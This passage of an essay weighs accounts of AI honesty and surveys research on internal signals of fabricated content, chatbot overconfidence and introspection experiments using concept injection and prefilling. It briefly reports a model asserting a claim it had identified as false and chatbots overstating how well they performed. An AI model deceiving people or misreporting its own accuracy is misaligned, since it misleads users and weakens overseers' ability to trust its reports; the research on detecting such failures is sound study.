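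The revised definition also answers the worry about strategic delusion. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective who must pass a lie detector test to infiltrate a flat-earth society, so he takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat. He is sincere when he says so at the meeting. But taking the pill and making the claim are both steps in a plan to deceive the society, which a speaker committed to honesty wouldn't have started. This answer works for a system that plans its own delusion. Its implications are less clear when training shifts a model's beliefs towards whatever earns approval, because the model then has no plan, and possibly nobody intended the shift.

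### Trusting a person and relying on a clock

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also limit which systems can be honest. They build on a distinction between trust and mere reliance. Kant's neighbours supposedly told the time by his regular habits. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. People rely on alarm clocks in the same way. To trust someone is to treat them as a person, who can betray you. So if honesty is about trust, only systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons can be honest.

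They don't say whether any AI qualifies, but they object to safety plans that require an AI to be honest but to lack agency. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be safe partly because it has no agency and partly because it is honest. On the trust-based account, a system without agency can be reliable but not honest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, at least avoids that inconsistency, because it discusses Claude much as one would discuss a person.

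Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp don't accept the restriction. They argue that artefacts have obligations that come from their functions and can be trustworthy if they fulfil them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues aren't convinced, but they accept that their own definition of honesty would cover tools that take part in conversations if Simion and Kelp are right.

Someone who needs a correct reference has much the same problem whichever account of honesty is right, though they may describe their complaint differently. An altimeter that still displays an altitude, with no warning, after its sensor has failed is a bad altimeter, whether or not anyone feels betrayed by it. Chatbots are unusual in how hard it is to judge when to rely on them. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) goes through the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new kind of challenge.

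### Two systems that cannot tell

Suppose two chatbots run on the same model, and neither can tell what it recalls from what it reconstructs. Both give the same hundred references when asked, in the proportions Niimi found: 15 completely correct, 68 that point to a real paper but get details wrong, and 17 that match no known paper. The first chatbot states every reference as a fact. The second adds the same sentence to each one, saying it can't tell whether it remembered the reference or made it up.

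| What honesty requires | States everything flatly | Says each time that it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what one believes | Honest where it has a belief, otherwise no clear verdict | Honest, if it believes the warning |
| Sincerity and Accuracy | No effort to check | No effort to check, but admits it |
| Avoiding bullshit | Soft bullshit, perhaps hard | Still soft bullshit |
| Truthfulness | Fails on 85 of the 100 | Passes easily |
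| Giving reasons for trust | Depends on what the user will do with them | Honest, if it can't say anything more useful |

The first chatbot fares best under the belief-based definition and worst under truthfulness. The trust-based account falls in between because its result depends on the listener. A user who wants a few leads to look up in a library loses little if one of them does not exist, but a lawyer about to cite them in court loses a great deal, and the first chatbot has given the lawyer no reason for caution. The user's purpose can be hard to guess, as Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out, because people use the same chatbot as a research assistant, a doctor and a friend, and each role has different rules of honesty.

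Frankfurt's original idea separates the two chatbots better than the soft version does. The first chatbot's page numbers suggest that they were looked up. If that counts as misrepresenting what the chatbot is doing, its references come close to hard bullshit. The second chatbot's warning removes this pretence, because a speaker who openly says they may be making something up isn't hiding what they are doing. But the second chatbot still produces its references in exactly the same way, so it is no better than the first by the definition of soft bullshit.

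Truthfulness is too easy on the second chatbot. "This reference may be invented" is true of all hundred, and in general a hedged statement is harder to falsify than a flat one. But a warning on every reference doesn't help the user choose between them, as the probabilities show. When a listener sees a warning $w$, the odds that the reference is invented become

$$\frac{P(\text{invented} \mid w)}{P(\text{real} \mid w)} = \frac{P(\text{invented})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(w \mid \text{invented})}{P(w \mid \text{real})}$$

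If every reference carries the warning, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 17 to 83, so the user still has to check all hundred. Suppose a third chatbot put the warning on 80% of the invented references and only 10% of the others. The last fraction would be 8, and about 22 references would carry the warning, of which roughly 14 would be invented. Among the other 78, only three or four would be invented. The user could check the 22 first and rely on the rest for anything that wasn't too important.

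A blanket warning has some use for people who have never used a chatbot, because they learn from it that the references may not exist, which they wouldn't learn from the first chatbot. But the warning adds nothing after the first few references. Many chat products display a standing notice that the model can make mistakes, which has the same limitation.

Some people would object to calling even the first chatbot dishonest. *Notes on Honesty* reports an argument that if "dishonest" comes to include sloppy thinking, people will lose a precise word for deliberate deception and become worse at defending themselves against liars. The worry is fair, because Claude Mythos 5.1's claim about the moon landing, which it had identified as false, deserves a different word from an invented page number. The trust-based account can partly meet the objection by treating the two as different degrees of dishonesty,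 but it loses the belief-based definition's sharp distinction between them.

How we should judge the second chatbot depends on whether its warning is accurate. If it has no information about which references it invented, it can only say "I can't tell", and it is as honest as Suze would be if she told Jeremy not to rely on her opinion. If something inside the model distinguishes the invented references from the real ones, and the chatbot could use it, then putting the same warning on all hundred withholds what the user most needs to know. Its answer would then be true but unhelpful, like Athanasius's "Not far away".

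## Whether models carry a signal that marks invented content

Stating every reference as fact looks more like a failure of honesty than of ability if a model's activations carry a signal that separates invented references from real ones, and that signal could affect what the model writes. Without such a signal, the model is closer to HW, who had no sign that his claim to have been married for four months was false.

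Much research since 2024 has looked for a signal that marks invented content. Researchers have found several candidates, but it isn't always clear what they indicate.

### The feeling of knowing

People often have a signal of this kind. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure they would recognize it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a rating of how likely one is to recognize an answer one can't currently recall. In the usual test, people try to answer a question, rate this feeling if they fail, and then try to pick the answer from several options.

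To score the ratings, psychologists take every pair of questions in which the person later recognized one answer and missed the other. They count the pairs in which the recognized answer had the higher rating, $C$, and those in which it had the lower one, $D$, and ignore ties. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma is then

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A person whose ratings put 70 of 100 pairs in the right order has a gamma of 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session*, which measured accuracy with gamma, the feeling of knowing was more accurate than people's judgements of how well they had learned something, but less accurate than their confidence in answers they had already given.

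Familiarity also affects the feeling of knowing, sometimes misleadingly. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, people had a stronger feeling of knowing for theories they could recall and for theories that were more familiar. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* tested this by changing the background against which a question appeared. When people couldn't recall an answer, they rated their feeling of knowing higher if they had seen the background before, even with a different item. Language models make a rather similar mistake.

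### Asking again and comparing the answers

The simplest evidence about a model comes from asking it the same question repeatedly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues that defines confabulations as wrong and arbitrary answers, turned this into a measurement. The researchers sample ten answers to a question, and a second program groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy of the question $x$, in the notation of *SEReDeEP* (2025), is

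$$SE(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\log p(C \mid x)$$

where $p(C \mid x)$ is the probability of the group $C$. In the simplest version, that is the share of the answers that fall into it. Suppose ten answers split into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then

$$SE = -(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

in nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning give 0.

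Llama 2 70B answered Portugal every time it was asked which country has fado as its national music. When it was asked about the function of a protein called STARD10, it gave a different answer each time. The program that groups answers by meaning sometimes makes mistakes. When the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

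Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Apart from ties, AUROC is gamma on a different scale, so a gamma of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.7. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while having the model judge whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698.

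Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and did not intend the method for such errors. But these errors may be common in cases that matter. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. When the names were more strongly associated, the model reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often over ten runs, even when that answer was wrong. For the most strongly associated names, most detection methods did barely better than chance.

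Different answers to a request for references don't necessarily mean that the references are invented. A librarian asked ten times for a paper on RFM analysis might name ten different real papers. A better test is to ask a question with one right answer, such as who wrote a given paper. The 2024 study did something like this with short biographies written by GPT-4. It split them into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The resulting scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

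Resampling happens outside the model, which normally writes one answer and has no others to compare it with. But *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that some of the same information is already in the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from those activations. These probes estimated semantic entropy from a single run. On Llama 2 7B, they detected fabrications better than probes trained on whether answers were correct, though not as well as methods that needed ten times as much computation. So when a model answers, its activations partly reflect whether it would answer differently next time, though this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

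### Familiar names

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this with the patterns that track whether a model recognizes a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on unknown or altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

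When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it declined nearly every question. When they removed the feature from the weights, the model declined far fewer questions about names it didn't know. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so later training apparently used a distinction the model already had.

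Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of features that lead the model to say it can't answer is active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress that group. The model answers when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the name is familiar. Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so the default features stay active and the model declines to answer questions about him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

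This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined that question too. People made much the same mistake of treating something familiar near the question as evidence about the answer when a familiar background raised their feeling of knowing.

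The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

The most interesting cases for judging honesty are those in which a model answers despite an active warning signal. Ferrando and colleagues looked for these by setting aside every question that a small Gemma chat model had declined. Among the remaining answers, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about things that nobody knows or has disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. So the model often answered while a feature associated with missing information was unusually active. But an AUROC of 0.732 means that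 when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the feature is more active before the right one about a quarter of the time. A model that declined whenever the feature was active would often decline questions it could answer.

The models' direct statements were less informative than their internal features. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know, although its features distinguished known names from unknown ones fairly well.

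### Wrong answers that resemble memories

If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the name is familiar and the answer has a real connection with it. Obama was born in Honolulu but lived and worked in Chicago for years. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination, because the model draws on something it learned about the person. An unassociated one has no such basis, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of somebody it has learned nothing about. (The association with Chicago is easy to misuse. The paper's own example of a true statement based on it is that Obama studied there, when in fact he taught there.)

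To tell the two kinds of wrong answer apart, the researchers blocked the model from using the name in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated wrong answers.

The table shows how well different methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, by AUROC.

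| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3 8B's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of Llama 3 8B's answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on Mistral 7B's last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of Mistral 7B's answer | 0.89 | 0.46 |

If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a chatbot wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers, an AUROC of 0.93 would let it flag about 79% of its errors, roughly matching the useful third chatbot that warned selectively. With an AUROC of 0.69, it would flag only about 28%.

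Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. They acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they defined associated errors as ones that depended heavily on the name. But they found the same resemblance when they interfered with other parts of the computation that the definition didn't use. When they trained Llama to decline, it learned to decline 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones, as one would expect if associated errors have no common pattern to learn.

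A user can't avoid associated errors by sticking to well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects by popularity, using Wikipedia page views. Associated errors rose from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. So models are wrong less often about popular subjects, but a larger share of their errors are hard to detect from the model's internal states.

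### Probes for truth

Some probe studies report much better results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for probes trained on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested on new items from the same four sets of questions and statements. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the models almost always carry a signal of truth in their middle layers.

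But a perfect score can also mean that the test was unintentionally easy. If the false items in a dataset tend to be longer or differently phrased, a probe can learn to recognize those differences. Researchers can check for this by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, did this with three small models and tried to remove such clues first. They had each model answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained a probe to judge whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer couldn't help the probe.

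On new questions from the same trivia set, these probes scored between 0.69 and 0.76. They scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, which Aiersilan also used, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set of questions about more obscure subjects. Probes trained in the ordinary way did better on the trivia set for two of the three models but worse in five of the six tests on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned some patterns specific to the trivia set. Aiersilan's models were larger, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. Even so, the range of 0.57 to 0.74 on HaluEval and PopQA is a better guide to how a probe would do on questions its makers hadn't anticipated.

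It is also uncertain when this signal arises. Bhandari and colleagues tested their trivia probes on activations from the end of the answer, before "True" or "False" was added. The probes still worked on Gemma, but did about as well as chance on Llama and had no significant success on Qwen. The probes for Llama and Qwen had therefore learned a pattern that depended on the added word. A model may assess an answer when prompted to, without having made that assessment in the same form while writing. A developer could still use such a signal afterwards, but it would be weaker evidence that the model disregarded information it had while writing.

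A signal in the activations may not concern the model's own knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on models that only read text written by others, and the probes could also detect unsupported statements. Someone who reads a summary alongside its source can spot an unsupported claim without having written it, and probes probably detect some of the same things any competent reader would notice. The paper didn't run the same test on the activations of the models that wrote the text, so those might contain an additional signal.

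### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can train a model to produce a signal, instead of looking for an existing one, and then examine what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. Before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, each model estimated its chance of being right, much like a person rating a feeling of knowing.

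Multiple choice makes it possible to separate two things that usually go together. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability $p$ it gives to the correct option. Its consistency is how far it concentrates its probability on any one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

which is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. An estimate that followed accuracy would be very low for this question, and one that followed consistency would be high.

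Before training, the percentages in the models' written output were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from written output and the second from a probe trained along with the models. The training also changed the network so that, with these changes in place, it could only estimate the original model's accuracy and could no longer answer the questions.

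The estimates followed accuracy more closely than consistency only when the test questions were similar to the training data. When Qwen3.5 9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on another, very similar kind, its estimates correlated 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. When it was trained on some medical specialties and tested on others, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. These medical estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, even though the model chose the same wrong option nearly every time on many questions. The estimates of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the researchers tested the models on science and medicine.

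Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills. The first is predicting which kinds of question they get right from their results on training questions, as an outside observer could. The second is reading their own state, specifically how concentrated their probabilities are. The second skill appeared earlier in training, worked on unfamiliar topics and still worked when the researchers put the probe in the middle of the network, where the first largely disappeared. The researchers conclude that errors a model makes consistently "may not be detectable from the inside", because a firmly held false belief and a firmly held true one can produce the same internal state.

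People may be similar. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they saw depended more closely on how consistently they gave an answer than on whether it was right. Yax and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so their result may not carry over to models that reason at length or write freely. But it fits the results for associated errors and semantic entropy, which came from quite different methods.

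### What chatbots say about their own accuracy

Users mostly see a model's words, not its activations. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a 2025 study led by Trent Cash in which people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and identifying sketches, then estimated how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People adjusted afterwards, so someone who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16. The chatbots didn't adjust, and if anything became more confident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

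These results span two years and come from models that companies have since replaced, and identifying a sketch isn't much like recalling a reference. The scoring experiment by Kalai and colleagues is more informative about later models, because its safeguard, answering twice, was in effect a two-sample consistency test. The safeguard helped whenever wrong answers lost a point, so the leading models of late 2025 still gave unstable answers that they would have scored better by withholding, even when the question stated the penalty.

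Newer models don't always decline to answer more often than older ones, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example. A model can learn more without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know, and we can't tell from a lower rate of declining alone which of the two has changed.

### Unstable, unfamiliar or invented

None of these signals directly distinguishes recall from reconstruction. Claude derived "Austin" from two facts about Dallas and Texas, but it would presumably give that answer every time, and all the names are familiar, so no signal would mark the answer as a reconstruction. A false statement that a model memorized because the training text often repeats it would also go unmarked. A half-memorized reference might come out with different page numbers each time and be flagged as invented, even though the paper is real and the model partly recalled it.

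Semantic entropy and the more general skill that Yax and colleagues found respond to instability, while the circuits in Gemma and Claude respond to unfamiliarity. These signals are useful because invented content is often unstable or unfamiliar. The marketing reference would probably have set off only the instability signal. RFM analysis is a standard topic, so GPT-4.1 may well have treated the request as one it could answer. But if someone had asked it several times who wrote "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", it would probably have named different people, since invented references rarely recur. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4.1's activations to check whether they reflected this instability.

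The case for calling flat assertion dishonest is therefore strongest for unstable answers and unfamiliar names, because the activations often contain a warning. The experiments on Gemma and Claude show that at least the warning about unfamiliar names can change what a model writes. A model that could have used such a warning but still stated the answer as fact has less of an excuse than HW. The case is much weaker for a false answer like "Obama was born in Chicago", which a model may give every time and produce in much the same way as a true one. "I can't tell" may be the most accurate thing a model could say about such an error, but it would have to say the same about many of its correct answers.

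## Whether models' self-reports draw on their internal states

When a chatbot says "I'm not certain this reference exists", it may be reporting a signal of uncertainty in its activations, or it may be writing what people usually write at that point. The wording would be the same either way. A model can learn from its training text to describe an inner life without drawing on its internal states, as Claude learned to describe carrying the 1 when explaining addition. A commenter on the forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* calls this "training in acting".

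To check a self-report, researchers need to know what was in the model's activations when it gave the report. Follow-up questions can't establish this, because the model could invent those answers as easily as the first one. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares this technique, called concept injection, to neurosurgery. Several groups have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, and they disagree about what it shows.

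### What counts as introspection

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore sets four conditions for a self-report.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude says it carried the 1, but it used another method |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model says it is a neural network only because training taught it to say so |
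| Internality | The state affects the report from inside, not through text the model has already written | A model notices that it keeps mentioning bread and concludes that bread is on its mind |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | A model starts to write "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" because researchers have boosted that word |

P.S.'s story about the chicken shed would fail the criterion of internality as well as accuracy, because the snow scene affected the story only through the card he could see his left hand had chosen.

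Metacognitive representation is the hardest condition to test. Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated it directly, and the indirect evidence for it depends on how the researcher words the question. A model can answer "What are you thinking about?" by outputting whatever word the injection has made likely. But that word doesn't answer the question of whether the model notices an injected thought. To report one, the model has to say "yes", which it presumably does because it has internally registered that its state is unusual.

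### Injecting a concept

To find the activation pattern for a word such as "oceans", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average for many other words removed whatever all such prompts have in common:

$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}$$

Here $a_c$ is the recording for the concept $c$, $\bar{a}$ is the average, and $v_c$ is the concept vector. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and replied, the program changed the activations $h$ at one layer to

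$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In one example, Lindsey injected the difference between text in capitals and ordinary text, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

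Lindsey tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought about bread only because the injection made it more likely to mention bread. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming to detect an injection. It still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Results were much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. An injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. Lindsey warns that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

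The successful replies may also mix real reports with invention, as some of Niimi's references mixed real details with invented ones. Opus 4.1 described the shouting thought as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. The experiment can confirm that the model noticed something and named it correctly, but not that anything felt intense.

### A word the model didn't choose

One of Lindsey's experiments uses prefilling, a feature of some chat software that lets a user write part of the model's reply. The researchers asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. They then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

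It might have done so by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an odd response, as any reader could. Or it might have consulted its earlier activations, which contained a prediction of what it was about to say. To find out, the researchers ran the same conversation again with the text unchanged, but injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply. The model now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it then backed away from its own reason as too strange.

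The researchers repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept reduced the disavowals more than injecting a random one did. Injecting the concept only afterwards, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared, which nobody could have learned from the transcript.

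P.S. was in a similar position when his left hand pointed to the shovel. His speaking hemisphere hadn't chosen that card, just as the model hadn't chosen "bread", but he explained the choice instead of disowning it. Without an injection, the model did better than P.S. because it disowned the word. With one, it behaved more like him, accepting the word as its own and giving a reason for it. But P.S.'s movement had a cause in his other hemisphere, whereas the prefilled word came from outside the model. The model also seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations before accepting it, and the injection worked by altering those activations so that the word looked intended. If P.S. made a comparable check, it didn't stop him from explaining the choice as his own.

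The forged activations may not have amounted to an intention. Injecting the concept of bread while the model reads a sentence might make the sentence seem to be about bread, and then "bread" would be a sensible response. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence. This shows that the model could still read the words, but not that it understood them the same way. The injection also worked best slightly over halfway through the model, whereas in the first experiment it worked best about two-thirds of the way through. The two abilities may therefore have little in common, even though both are called introspection.

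### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But both were much worse at naming the injected concept. Even at the best layer for naming, Qwen was right 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%.

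Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases (74.8%) where it named a wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognized the concept, injecting "oceans" should sometimes have produced "rivers" or "water". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then invent the content.

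Three further experiments support this conclusion. In the first, the researchers made the models output the concept word, such as "Bread", before the question. This improved naming of the concept more than detection of the injection. At one layer, Qwen's correct answers rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. The model still detected the injection about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept far less. In the third, they measured when the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. If the model had recognized the concept at once, right guesses should not have taken longer. More likely, the continuing injection gradually made the right word easier to produce.

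This combination of a real signal and an invented explanation resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. It is also a clearer case of confabulation than an invented reference, because researchers know exactly what the model was wrong about. But the detection is less reliable than the low rate of false alarms suggests. When a thought was injected at many of the layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had. Even at a layer where it did better on that control, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. The injections plainly made Qwen more agreeable, but that was not their only effect, because it claimed to notice its own injection more often than it made either of those claims.

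Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that models retain more of an injected concept's content than their guesses suggest. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking whether a concept had been injected. Any trace had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. Without help, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% when nothing had been injected and 0.3% when a concept had. After it read a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the figures were 0.8% and 39.9%.

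The researchers also gave it a list of nine concepts and asked which they had injected. They measured the answers by mutual information, the amount that knowing the model's answer $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the injected concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Nine equally likely concepts give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of uncertainty. With the best prompt, the model's answers reduced this by 1.66 bits on average, leaving 1.51 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between $2^{1.51} \approx 2.8$ equally likely concepts. Accuracy varied widely by concept. The model identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never identified cats or bread.

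These figures come from a layer just before the end of the network, where the researchers could read the model's leanings directly. The signal became much weaker in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may leave traces that researchers can read but the model never recognizes as its own state. That is possible, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that helped the model notice injections also tended to help it identify them, as one would expect if both abilities used the same information. Two larger models showed no significant link between the two abilities.

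*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. By default, some features push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress these "No" features. The circuit in Claude that declines questions about unfamiliar names works the same way. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate features in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

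The base model, trained only to predict text, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, still couldn't tell the difference after training to imitate good answers, but could after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues also found that training models to refuse requests suppresses reports of injections. When they removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma, it detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, and both detected and named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

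So a model's denial that it noticed anything may be no more reliable than a claim that it did. The improvement in naming also suggests that some of the content was available all along. But the injection continued while Gemma replied, and Macar and colleagues think it unsurprising that a model says "bread" when researchers keep adding the pattern for bread.

### What outsiders could have guessed

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means having information about a model's states that an outside observer with the same text would lack. Second-order computation means that something inside the model represents its state as a state and doesn't merely react to it. If a program printed "My activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large, its reports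 could be accurate and causally grounded, yet few people would say that it introspects.

Singh and colleagues found that one line of research hadn't established even that models have privileged access to their internal states. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of each sentence, and it did as well as Llama or better. When they computed the labels in a way that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. Nisbett and Bellows had used the same kind of comparison when they asked outsiders to guess what had influenced a judgement.

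Concept injection does give the model information that isn't in the text, so Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the condition of privileged access. They object that "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could report only an injection or nothing, they often called these trials injections. When they could also choose "prompt manipulation", they still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

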